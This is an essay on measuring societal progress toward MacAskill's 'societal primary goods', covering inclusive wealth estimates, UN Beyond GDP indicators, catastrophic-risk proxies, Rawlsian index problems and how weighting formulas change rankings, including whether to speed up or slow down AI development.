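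A hectare of wetland that provides flood protection worth $500 a year has a value of 500/0.05 = $10,000 at a discount rate of 5%, and $25,000 at 2%. If the protection becomes 1% more valuable every year because wetlands are getting scarcer, these figures rise to $12,500 and $50,000. The value of the same wetland therefore varies fivefold depending on the discount rate and whether growing scarcity is included.

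Dasgupta accepts that these prices reflect ethical values. In his example, a sacred object would have an unlimited price. People who hold a mountain sacred will therefore think mining it makes their country poorer, whatever the government builds with the proceeds, while their neighbours may think the country has become richer. He also calls the prices of natural capital deeply contentious and doesn't expect national statistical offices to produce full inclusive wealth accounts.

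Adding the stocks together also implies that more of one can make up for less of another. Dasgupta thinks this is often true of materials, as when coal replaced wood and solar panels replaced coal. But he doesn't think it is true of ecological processes such as pollination, soil renewal and climate regulation, because serious damage to one disrupts the others. In theory, a stock's shadow price would rise steeply as the stock neared collapse, but a statistician using last year's price could still record only a small loss just beforehand.

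Institutions create a similar problem. Dasgupta treats them as affecting the value of capital stocks rather than as a separate stock, so a factory is worth less in a country that is sliding into civil war. If a country builds roads and schools for ten years while its courts decay, its statisticians will report that it is getting richer unless they revise the prices they use.

The same goes for catastrophic risk, which affects measured wealth only if the forecast behind the prices includes it. Since 2008, the international rules for national accounts have classed weapons systems as produced capital, so an arms race can add to a country's measured capital while making the country's future less secure.

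### Two estimates with opposite signs

UNEP and the World Bank both publish wealth estimates for most countries, but they disagree about whether global wealth per person has risen.

| | UNEP | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2019 | 1995–2020 |
| Countries | 163 | 151 |
| Wealth per person | down 5% | up about 21% |
| Produced capital per person | up over 90% | up 47% |
| Natural capital per person | down over 50% | renewable down over 20%, nonrenewable down 2.5% |
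| Natural capital as a share of wealth at the end | about 18% | about 8% |

Both projects find that people have built a great deal and used up a lot of nature, but they differ on how much nature has gone and how much it was worth. The World Bank notes that they also cover different assets, estimate human capital differently and use different concepts of value. The Bank's prices follow national accounting standards, which makes its figures easier to compare with GDP, but these prices are further from the shadow prices in the theorem. The Bank doesn't yet value water as a separate asset, and it excludes the atmosphere and the high seas.

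UNEP's headline figures are also hard to reconcile. UNEP reports that total inclusive wealth rose by 49% while the population grew by 45%, from 5.3 to 7.7 billion. That would leave wealth per person about 3% higher, so the 5% fall must come from a different calculation.

The results depend so much on method that neither global total is a good basis for deciding whether humanity is on a sustainable path. The estimates are more useful for finding countries where GDP per person is rising while wealth per person is falling, which was the case for 15% of countries in the World Bank's data. Someone who doubts the Bank's prices can still check whether those countries have fewer fish or trees.

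Another approach, closer to Sen's idea, is to calculate what people are able to do. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), start with a model of the world and a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal, they estimate how likely the person would be to achieve it, allowing for imperfect reasoning and for how other people usually behave. People have more power if they could achieve more goals, or achieve them more reliably, and the overall measure gives extra weight to those with little power. Heitzig and Potham designed it as an objective for AI systems, not a national statistic. Unlike Turner and colleagues' measure, it doesn't assume that people choose perfectly, and unlike inclusive wealth, it doesn't need a single account of what is valuable. But someone still has to choose the range of goals, and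 the calculation needs a model that predicts what would happen if people pursued each one. Researchers can build such a model for a small simulated world, but nobody has one for a country.

### Coordination

The ability to coordinate is harder to measure than abundance because it may never be used. We can define it as the ability of groups to make and keep agreements that leave all of them better off than a conflict would. Wars are failures of this ability, but we can't infer it from peace alone. Two countries may be at peace because they are good at settling disputes, because each fears the other's weapons, or because they have had nothing to fight about.

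The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP offers several possible indicators. One is the number of deaths from conflict per 100,000 people, although only a third of countries in conflict produce this figure. The group measures social capital by the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and institutional capital by the share who have confidence in the civil service. Surveys provide both figures for only 56% of countries, and the latest data available in early 2026 were from 2022.

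These questions are at best indirect evidence about coordination. People may trust the civil service because it is competent, or because the government censors reports of its failures. Trust among citizens is also weak evidence of whether their government can reach an agreement with a rival. The expert group acknowledges that good indicators of how countries affect one another don't yet exist, and suggests developing some, for example on countries' involvement in mediation.

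It deliberately left out "enablers", such as effective government and the capacity for research, to keep the set of outcomes easy to interpret. That makes sense for describing how people live now, but enablers may matter most when choosing intermediate targets, because they affect what a society can do later.

A more direct indicator would be the share of disputes that groups settle peacefully. But the most capable societies settle many disputes before anyone else notices them. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 disputes. A settles 90 in private, and 5 of the 10 that become public. B settles 50 in private, and 40 of the 50 that become public. An observer who sees only public disputes would calculate a success rate of 50% for A and 80% for B, although A has settled 95 disputes in all and B only 90.

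Researchers could partly avoid this by starting with situations that nearly always cause friction, such as a river that crosses a border, and checking whether the countries involved have a working agreement. This would measure only one kind of coordination, since a country that is good at sharing rivers might be bad at controlling weapons. Several such narrow indicators would still be better evidence than a general question about trust.

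### Catastrophic risk

Human extinction and the collapse of civilisation have no past cases to count. The years since 1945 without a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation provide only weak evidence about the risk. If the risk had been 0.1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years would have been 92%. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 45%, and at 3.7% it would have been about 5%, which is roughly where statisticians start to reject a hypothesis.

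The record therefore fits any constant risk from almost zero to nearly 4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving the next century would be close to 100% at the lower end of that range and about 2% at the upper end. Even this range may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody would be here to look at the record if such a war had killed everyone.

None of the UN group's 31 indicators covers catastrophic risk as such. Greenhouse gas emissions come closest, but they concern only one danger. The group also wants to measure resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and adapt, but calls it notoriously difficult to measure.

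An analyst can break the risk of a rare disaster into parts and count the parts that happen often enough to measure. If a nuclear power has two serious false alarms per decade, and each has a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk from false alarms is about 2% per decade. Officials can count the alarms, but the 1% is a judgement. If the country halves the number of alarms and nothing else changes, it halves this part of the risk, whether the chance of escalation was 1% or 0.01%. A proxy can therefore show that a society is becoming safer even when the total risk is unknown.

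This works only if officials count alarms honestly and the other parts of the risk stay the same. Better sensors might detect threats that officials used to miss, so recorded alarms go up as the danger goes down. A government might also report fewer alarms because it has become more secretive.

Analysts can also measure safeguards, such as how quickly laboratories identify a new virus or how many vaccine doses factories could make in 100 days. They can test some safeguards in drills, without waiting for a disaster. But safeguards are means, so Sen's objection applies to them too. The same stock of vaccine protects fewer people in a country where many refuse it or there are no roads to deliver it.

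Forecasters can supply the missing probabilities, and researchers can check the forecasters' accuracy on frequent events. But a forecaster who predicts ordinary disease outbreaks well may have no special insight into one that would kill billions. Targets for particular dangers, such as fewer false alarms or faster detection of new diseases, are therefore more reliable than a single figure for total risk.

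### Indicators in government

The expert group preferred indicators that were relevant to policy, easy to understand, based on agreed international methods and already produced regularly. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries can start using them immediately. The drawback is that these criteria favour what statisticians already measure. Of the group's four components, sustainability is the most concerned with the future, and the group says the sustainability indicators need more work.

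Only 18% of countries have data on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services. The series the group uses for biodiversity ends in 2014, and several other indicators are two to four years out of date. A government that relied on these outdated indicators could finish its term before it saw the results of its policies.

Governments have not yet adopted the proposal. According to the UN (2026), talks resumed in November 2026 and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution, but countries disagree about whether to have a single headline number. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own.

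Wales has gone further by making indicators a legal requirement. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for the country and requires ministers to publish national indicators and set milestones with dates. There are now 50 indicators and 17 milestones. The milestones include using only Wales's fair share of the world's resources and having a million Welsh speakers, both by 2050. Many people in Wales want more Welsh speakers as an end in itself, rather than as something that would be useful whatever future they chose, so the system mixes intermediate targets with ultimate ones.

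The Act has influenced some decisions, but decisions that changed because of an indicator are harder to find. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to build a new motorway near Newport because of its cost and its effects on the environment. The Future Generations Commissioner, whose office the Act created, had opposed the road on the basis of the Act's general duty to consider the long term, and ministers did not set the first milestones until two years after the decision. The government had also adopted its target of a million Welsh speakers by 2017, before the milestones existed. The 2021 census counted about 538,000 speakers, some 24,000 fewer than ten years earlier.

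## How to weigh one good against another

A government that tracks 50 indicators will usually find that some rise while others fall. The same can happen with MacAskill's five societal primary goods. If one society has at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one, it is ahead no matter how important each good is. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much of one good makes up for a shortage of another. Cowen and Bostrom avoid this decision only by choosing a single target.

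Suppose society A scores 0.9 out of 1 for abundance and 0.4 for safety from catastrophe, while society B scores 0.6 and 0.65. Neither society scores higher on both. Rawls faced the same problem when he compared individuals.

### The index problem in Rawls

Rawls's "difference principle" allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people, and he proposed an index of primary goods to identify who they are. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that such an index needs weights that Rawls hadn't supplied. Arrow's example was a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. To count this person as worse off than a healthy person with the same income, Rawls would have to add health to the index and say how much income makes up for poor health.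 Arrow concluded that combining several primary goods is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction directly, which is the problem the goods were meant to solve.

Others then looked for formal limits. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, presented an impossibility result for the theory, and later work in social choice found that Rawls's argument permits only very simple and unattractive ways of combining the goods. A short argument shows why. Suppose an index of liberty and wealth has to meet three conditions:

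- it ranks every pair of bundles, and does so consistently;
- more of one good with no less of the other is always better;
- its rankings don't change if someone renumbers the scale of either good, as long as larger amounts keep larger numbers.

The third condition makes sense if nobody knows what a unit of liberty is. A bundle with 2 of liberty and 1 of wealth can be written (2, 1). By renumbering the scales, we can turn the pair (2, 1) and (1, 2) into any other pair in which one bundle has more liberty and the other has more wealth, however large or small the differences. The index therefore has to rank all such pairs the same way. It can't rank the two bundles as equal, because (2, 1) would then be equal to both (1, 2) and (1, 3), although (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). So either the tiniest gain in liberty outweighs any amount of wealth, or the reverse.

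An index that allows ordinary trade-offs has to break one of these conditions. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard gives up the first. His version of the difference principle ranks people's prospects without an index, leaving some pairs unranked. Most statisticians give up the third, so they have to defend their units.

Gibbard also showed that the difference principle can conflict with the Pareto principle even when income is the only good. The Pareto principle is that a change everyone prefers is an improvement. Suppose the poorest workers earn $20,000 for a 60-hour week, and a reform would give them $18,000 for 40 hours. If everyone prefers the reform, the Pareto principle favours it, but a rule that maximises the lowest income forbids it.

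### Two answers that work for individuals

Rawls's main answer was to put the goods in order of priority. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he put equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second. Everyone in a just society has these equally, so citizens can differ only in the remaining primary goods, of which only income and wealth count in the simplest version of the theory. Rawls left the detailed weights to later stages, when lawmakers would know more about their society. He admitted that income alone could not settle the choice between a private-property democracy and democratic socialism, because that choice depends on the weights of the other goods.

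Arrow pointed out that the priority of liberty rests on the empirical claim that people won't trade liberty for more wealth once they have reached a certain level of it. Even if that is true, strict priority would not work for safety from catastrophe. It is workable for liberties because a society can grant them in full and then attend to other things, but safety is never complete. If safety had strict priority, a society would have to accept any loss of wealth to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, and abundance would never affect a decision.

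Rawls also thought that the index needed weights only for the least advantaged group. To set them, he would ask which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, complains that Rawls falls back on intuition here and calls Rawls's treatment of the problem "arbitrary in the extreme".

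This answer has no obvious counterpart for societies, whatever its merits for individuals. A policy that slows growth and lowers the risk of extinction affects everyone, and identifying the poorest group doesn't tell us how to balance the two effects. People in a society also want different things, so there is no representative member whose preferences could set the weights.

Letting each society use its own weights leads to a contradiction. Suppose the people of North care most about abundance and would rather have A's scores, while the people of South care most about safety and would rather have B's. Suppose also that two countries with identical scores are equally well off. Then:

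1. North with A's scores is better off than North with B's, by North's values.
2. North with B's scores is as well off as South with B's.
3. South with B's scores is better off than South with A's, by South's values.
4. South with A's scores is as well off as North with A's.

Together these imply that North with A's scores is better off than itself. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) describes this as a deep-rooted tension between respecting the norms of different communities and holding that anyone with at least as much of everything is at least as well off. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) finds the same incoherence in theories that compare people by their resources but weight those resources by each person's own idea of a good life.

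To rank North against South, an analyst therefore has to overrule at least one country's values or give up the principle that equal goods mean equal advantage. This is less of a problem for a society that only wants to compare its own possible futures, but its citizens still have to agree on a single set of weights.

### How the formula changes the ranking

The ranking depends on both the weights and the formula that combines the scores. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of two scores is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

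| Formula | A (0.9 and 0.4) | B (0.6 and 0.65) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.650 | 0.625 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.600 | 0.624 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.400 | 0.600 | B |

With the arithmetic mean, the goods are perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in abundance always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety. With the geometric mean, a 1% gain in one good makes up for a loss of about 1% in the other, so each point of a good matters more when a society has little of it. If only the lower score counts, no amount of abundance can make up for poor safety.

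All three are special cases of one formula. With equal weights and scores x and y, it is

M = ((x^ρ + y^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. M approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and the lower score as ρ goes to negative infinity. In this example, A scores higher when ρ is above about 0.5, and B scores higher when ρ is below that.

The weights can also change the order. If safety has weight w in the arithmetic mean, A's total is 0.9 − 0.5w and B's is 0.6 + 0.05w, so B ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.545. With the geometric mean, B ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.455. Two people who both give safety a weight of 0.5 will therefore rank A and B differently if one uses the arithmetic mean and the other uses the geometric mean.

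Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the analyst has scaled the scores. If the top of the abundance scale were twice as high, A's abundance score would be 0.45 and B's would be 0.3. The arithmetic means would then be 0.425 for A and 0.475 for B, so B would lead. Doubling the top of the scale doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean, because it halves both abundance scores, but moving the zero can. If a lower zero on the safety scale raised A's safety score from 0.4 to 0.7 and B's from 0.65 to 0.825, A would lead by 0.79 to 0.70.

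Sometimes the meaning of the scores determines the formula. If the safety score is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the abundance score is the value of the future if we avoid it, then the expected value is their product, as in MacAskill and Assadi's formula. The product is 0.36 for A and 0.39 for B, so B ranks higher, as it does with the geometric mean, and nobody has to choose weights. But abundance is only part of what makes a surviving future valuable. Someone who thinks extra wealth does little to improve the long run would give abundance a smaller exponent, which is equivalent to a lower weight.

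### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index shows the risk of choosing a formula without checking the trade-offs it implies. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for life expectancy, education and income. The UN Development Programme then switched to the geometric mean because it no longer wanted to treat the three as perfect substitutes.

Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, worked out how much extra income would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For the new index, this price is

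Y × ln(Y / Y₀) / (L − L₀),

where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are the levels that score zero, which were $163 and 20 years in 2010. Income in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, was only slightly above $163, so its income score was close to zero and a few cents more raised it by a large percentage.

As a result, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) found, the index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised income there by $0.52 per person and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's score. The value was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. If the designers had kept the arithmetic mean and used the new scales, a year of life would have been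 worth about 10% of income in every country, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe.

One defender of the index, Francisco Rodríguez, argued that these prices were irrelevant and that it was wrong even to calculate them. But he also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could not consistently hold both positions. That seems right, since the designers changed the formula because of its trade-offs and so can't object when someone calculates the new ones.

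Better trade-offs don't always produce better rankings, however. Ravallion recommended an alternative in which each score is raised to a power below 1 before averaging. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that this type of index has more sensible trade-offs than the official one, but finds that it ranks countries less sensibly. The designers of an index of societal primary goods should therefore check both its trade-offs and its rankings before using it. For example, they should calculate how much income a poor society and a rich one could each lose without lowering their scores if the yearly risk of catastrophe fell by one in a million.

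### Comparing societies without agreed weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on some comparisons. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, by the economists Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), tests which rankings hold when the weights in an arithmetic mean change. A ranking of two countries is fully robust if no set of weights can reverse it, which requires the higher-ranked country to score at least as high as the other on every component. Such a ranking also holds if the scales are renumbered in a way that keeps scores in the same order.

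The test can distinguish between comparisons that look identical in a published table. In the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no change in the weights could reverse its lead. Ireland scored lower than Canada on health, and raising the weight on health from 33% to 43% was enough to put Canada ahead.

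For rankings that aren't fully robust, Foster and colleagues measure how much the weights can change before the order might reverse. Let d be the leader's margin under the original weights and c the largest margin the other country could have under any weights. Then

r = d / (d + c).

Suppose a critic may redistribute a share of the total weight in any way, while the rest keeps its original proportions. The leader stays ahead as long as that share is less than r. For Ireland and Canada, r is about 14%. For societies A and B, d is 0.025 and c is 0.25, so r is only 9%. Anyone who reports that A is ahead should therefore add that a small change in the weights could reverse the result.

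Most comparisons in the index were much more secure. An earlier version by Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries, just under 70%, were fully robust. About 92% of pairs had an r of at least 25%. Among the top ten countries, however, only 4 of the 45 pairs were fully robust.

Rankings based on societal primary goods would probably be robust less often. As Foster and colleagues explain in *Composite Indices*, the share of robust rankings depends on how closely the components move together. Countries with high incomes also tend to have long lives and good schools. If the three components had been unrelated, only about a quarter of pairs of countries would have been fully robust, since the other two components would each have an even chance of agreeing with the first. For five unrelated goods, the share would be one in sixteen. It could be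 lower if some goods conflict, as abundance and safety do when a new technology makes people both richer and less safe.

People can also agree on a range of weights. Seth and McGillivray assume agreed upper and lower limits on each component's weight, then test whether a country has improved under every set of weights within those limits. If everyone accepts a weight on safety between 0.3 and 0.5, A beats B on the arithmetic mean at every weight in that range. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8, B beats A. If it is 0.4 to 0.7, the order depends on the weight, so people have to leave the two unranked or narrow their disagreement. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the arithmetic mean changes in a straight line as the weight changes.

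A society could also set a minimum level for each good. This resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls the sufficiency view, which gives priority only to people below a certain threshold. A society might require a safety score of at least 0.5 and then maximize abundance. Only B would qualify. With a minimum of 0.35, both would qualify, and the society would choose A because it has more abundance.

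Minimum levels avoid the problem with strict priorities, because safety stops taking precedence once a society has enough of it. They also suit the way people often argue about danger, since neighbours who can't agree on how much money extra safety is worth may agree that a certain level of risk is intolerable. But they may disagree again when they have to set the exact minimum. A strict minimum also makes small differences around it too important. If the minimum were 0.5, a safety score of 0.49 would disqualify a society however well it did on everything else.

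### Speeding up AI or slowing it down

Commenting on the forum copy of MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a reader called Simon pointed out that protopians plausibly also work towards societal primary goods, and asked for examples where the two approaches recommend different actions. The essay gives one possible example, the speed of AI development, where slowing down would leave time to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

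MacAskill's list alone can't settle whether to go faster or slower. Abundance and technological capability favour speed, while coordination and a low risk of catastrophe favour slowing down. If going faster leads to A's scores and going slower leads to B's, the right choice depends on the weights and the formula, so two people who both aim at viatopia could accept the same list and forecasts and still disagree. Tristan Katz, another commenter, thought the priority must be to delay the transition until it is safe, which amounts to giving safety a very high weight.

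A rough calculation shows how much the weight given to future people can matter. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Suppose also that the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, that reduction saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the delay is a mistake. Counting 800 billion future people as well raises the figure to about 808 million, which makes the delay clearly worth it.

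Someone who counts only living people should accept a year's delay if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, while for someone who also counts future people the threshold is about 0.0074 points. They will give the same advice unless the reduction falls between these figures. This partly answers Simon, because protopians and people who aim at viatopia can want the same goods and still weigh them differently.

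The names of the two positions don't determine those weights, though. A protopian can care about future generations, and someone aiming at viatopia can give survival less weight because they think the future is likely to go badly. MacAskill's framework adds the principle that each good should be weighted by how much it raises the expected value of the long-run future. These weights are similar to the shadow prices in inclusive wealth and just as hard to calculate. In the hard cases, people who use the list therefore need to estimate how much each good contributes to a future they can't yet describe.

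Simon suggested relying on markets, with competition policy and taxes on harmful side effects. If that worked, market prices could serve as weights. Toby Ord replied that well-functioning markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion can meet that standard. Markets can lead to a much fairer outcome after a large enough redistribution, but somebody has to decide who should receive what. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential.

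Some choices about the speed of AI don't require weighing one good against another. If one country slows down while its rivals carry on, it may lose abundance and technological capability without making anyone safer. A plan with those effects is worse on two of the goods and better on none, so both sides should reject it.

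## When people disagree about what is good

People can disagree about how to weigh abundance against safety and still agree that both are worth having. But some people want less of a listed good, or none of it, and changing the weights won't make the list neutral between them and everyone else. Critics raised this problem about Rawls's primary goods within two years of the publication of *A Theory of Justice*.

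### Ways of life that suit the list badly

In 1973, the philosopher Adina Schwartz objected that people who choose principles to get more primary goods will create a society driven by the desire for more wealth. As Piper recounts in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz thought that someone who turned out to be a socialist once the veil of ignorance was lifted would find that society unacceptable. Rawls's remark that nobody has to accept more wealth than they wish does little to answer this objection, because a socialist who gives money away still has to live among people who compete for it.

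Thomas Nagel argued in the same year that primary goods favour individualistic ideas of a good life over those that depend on people's relationships. Money and liberty are much more useful to someone who wants to climb mountains than to someone who wants to live in a village where everyone shares the harvest, because the second person also needs neighbours who want to live that way.

Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, examines several attempts to defend the list. Allen Buchanan argued that anyone's idea of the good might be wrong, so every rational person should want the means to re-examine it and to live by a new one, including free speech and wealth. Kis replies that people can admit they might be wrong without wanting either. A conservative who follows Leo Strauss may think that unlimited public debate destroys the traditions on which sound judgement depends, and that criticism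 is safer among a few discreet scholars. An ascetic who gives away everything beyond bare subsistence won't save money in case they later become a hedonist, because saving would betray their present beliefs.

Will Kymlicka offered a different defence. If a communal way of life fails because too few people freely choose to join it, its supporters can't blame the list. Kis answers that such a way of life could disappear without anyone choosing to end it. Suppose farmers give their surplus to neighbours who have had a bad harvest. One year, some of them sell part of the surplus instead, expecting everyone else to go on giving. If most farmers do this, those with bad harvests have to borrow, and their debts leave them with nothing to give in later years. Kis thinks the communal ideal is mistaken, but rightly says that the success of markets doesn't prove that it is. The example is awkward for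 MacAskill because the ability to reap gains from trade is one of his five societal primary goods.

### What citizens need

Rawls replied in his 1982 essay, in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, that the list of primary goods should not depend on what people happen to want. He admitted that *A Theory of Justice* had left it unclear whether the list rested on social facts alone or on an ideal of the person, and he now based it on the ideal. The list would stand even if a survey of history found few or no final ends that people share. It set out what free and equal citizens need to cooperate fairly and to revise their ideas of a good life. For example, freedom of conscience lets them reconsider their beliefs, and free choice of occupation lets them act on a change of mind.

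In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls presented the free and equal citizen as a political ideal, which people could accept for their shared institutions without accepting it as the whole truth about human life. To refute the list, the Straussian and the socialist now have to argue that this ideal is the wrong starting point, because not wanting what is on the list is no longer enough.

Rawls also rejected the goal of enabling everyone to advance their ends, whatever these are. In the 1982 essay he called this neither possible nor desirable, since some people want to oppress others. He also held people responsible for their tastes. In his view, someone who is miserable without expensive wine has no claim to a larger income than someone content with milk, bread and beans.

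MacAskill's definition, in his essay for Forethought, still makes the kind of factual claim about people's aims that Rawls abandoned. MacAskill could defend it by showing that the goods help with nearly all the aims people actually have, but then every real counterexample would count against it. Or he could follow Rawls and base the list on a political ideal, such as a society whose members can live together and change course without any group dominating the others. That would protect the list from counterexamples, but the list would no longer be neutral, and it would need to include the liberties missing from the five goods.

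MacAskill's separate conditions for steering already rely on an ideal like this. One is that people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, which is close to Rawls's capacity to revise an idea of the good. But Rawls was writing for constitutional democracies, where he could claim that public culture already contained his ideal of the citizen. MacAskill is writing about the future of humanity, and billions of people live under governments that reject that ideal.

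### Outlooks that reject a listed good

Some people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Magnus Vinding defends this priority in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). Brian Tomasik, an essayist with similar views, has argued that settling space could multiply suffering, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets or by running computer simulations that feel pain. On this view, abundance and technology are dangerous because they increase the amount of suffering a society can cause, and lowering the risk of extinction is good only if the survivors don't spread practices like factory farming through space.

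In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Suppose each increase in a society's wealth adds eight units of happiness and one of suffering. The increase is worth 8 − 4 = 4 if suffering has a weight of 4, but 8 − 10 = −2 if it has a weight of 10. Whether abundance is good can therefore depend on which weight in MacAskill's range is used. He still thinks that making good futures better is probably the higher priority, partly because he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things.

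Deep ecologists value nonhuman life for its own sake. According to the platform that Arne Naess and George Sessions wrote in 1984, people may reduce the richness and diversity of life only to satisfy vital needs, and other species can flourish only if the human population shrinks. These principles are hard to reconcile with material abundance for ten billion people. Supporters of degrowth have a narrower objection. In *Less Is More* (2020), the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that rich countries should use less energy and fewer materials. But he has also called degrowth a theory of "radical abundance", meaning that good public services and shared resources would let people live well without high incomes. He could therefore accept the word "abundance" on MacAskill's list and object only to measuring it by income per person.

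Many religious people don't want their deepest values to stay open to revision. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that the Catholic Church must always keep the meaning it has given to its dogmas. A Catholic who accepts this can debate how to apply a doctrine but has little reason to want a society that might come to reject it through argument. In the United States, some Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1972. More schooling would probably have made the children better at questioning their community's values, which was one of the parents' fears.

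Groups that want to preserve a whole culture have a similar problem with Rawls. *Liberalism, Primary Goods* considers Quebecois and aboriginal Canadians, who might argue in neutral terms that justice requires preserving cultures in general. But Rawls does not allow a liberal state to aim to preserve a culture.

Egalitarians may want everything on MacAskill's list and still object that it counts only totals. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), T. M. Scanlon argues that large inequalities can give the rich unacceptable control over other people's lives and make political institutions unfair. Suppose growth raises the income of a society's poorer half from 10 to 12 and the richer half's from 100 to 1,000. Everyone has more, but the poorer half's share of income falls from 9% to about 1%, and its political influence may fall too. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference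 Principle*, Otsuka (2025) points out that Rawls's later defence of the difference principle takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark. An equal division of the original income would have given each half 55, so the poorer half's 12 is far below that benchmark.

These outlooks differ least over avoiding war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hobbes's point that almost anyone needs personal security and an absence of social chaos to live a good life, which applies to the Amish farmer as much as the economist. Abundance and technology are the most disputed goods. The claim that these goods help "whatever the aim" is false if it means every aim people now have. The narrower claim that peace and safety from sudden disaster help with most of those aims is much easier to defend.

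### Agreeing on a target for different reasons

People can support the same target for different reasons. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where citizens with opposed religious and philosophical doctrines accept the same political principles, each on the basis of their own doctrine. A Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, a Kantian out of respect for autonomy, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win, like the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. In an overlapping consensus, a group would keep to the principles even if it became strong enough to impose its own doctrine.

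In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a particular case without settling the deeper principles. For example, they may agree to protect an endangered species, although some feel a duty to nature and others hope the species will provide new medicines. A utilitarian, a bishop and a deep ecologist could similarly agree to ban engineered plagues without discussing their reasons.

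New knowledge can break such an agreement by removing one side's reason for it. If chemists learned to design any medicine from scratch, people who wanted to save species for their medicines would lose interest in saving them. New abilities also raise cases the parties never discussed. If biologists could make a virus that wiped out malaria-carrying mosquitoes, a health minister might want to use it and a deep ecologist might not. They couldn't settle that disagreement by reading the text of a ban on plagues.

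An overlapping consensus goes deeper, but it could still break down as technology gives people more power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two theories of wellbeing, one that values pleasure and one that values getting what you want. Both favour good health today. With far better technology, the most pleasurable life might be one of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second theory could rank below an ordinary life.

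Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought cites this as a reason not to infer too much from agreement. But the example also suggests that a truce can turn into sincere agreement over a few generations, as Rawls hoped.

If people can foresee that their aims will diverge, they have a reason to agree in advance on how to settle disputes, while none of them yet knows who will be strongest. How much those disputes would matter depends on how a society gets from a waystation to a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three routes.

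### Easy eutopia and convergence

"Eutopia" is their word for a near-best future. It is easy to reach if societies with very different values would all come close to the best feasible outcome without aiming for it. Disagreement about values would then do little harm, and the most important goods would be a very low risk of catastrophe and enough abundance and technology to end poverty and disease.

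MacAskill and Moorhouse think a good future is a small target. A society could be rich and free but still go badly wrong. For example, it might keep digital minds in servitude and design them never to complain. Some useful things, such as knowledge, may also be valuable in themselves, so people might create a lot of value while pursuing other aims. But people who want knowledge only as a means will probably produce much less of it than people who value it for its own sake, just as someone who buys books only to read them will own far fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

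A society could still hit a small target through convergence, if most people with power came to understand what is good and wanted to bring it about. Even a dictator might then produce an excellent future, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. Good conditions for reflection would then matter most, along with enough safety and time to finish reflecting before anything becomes permanent, and sharing power widely would matter less.

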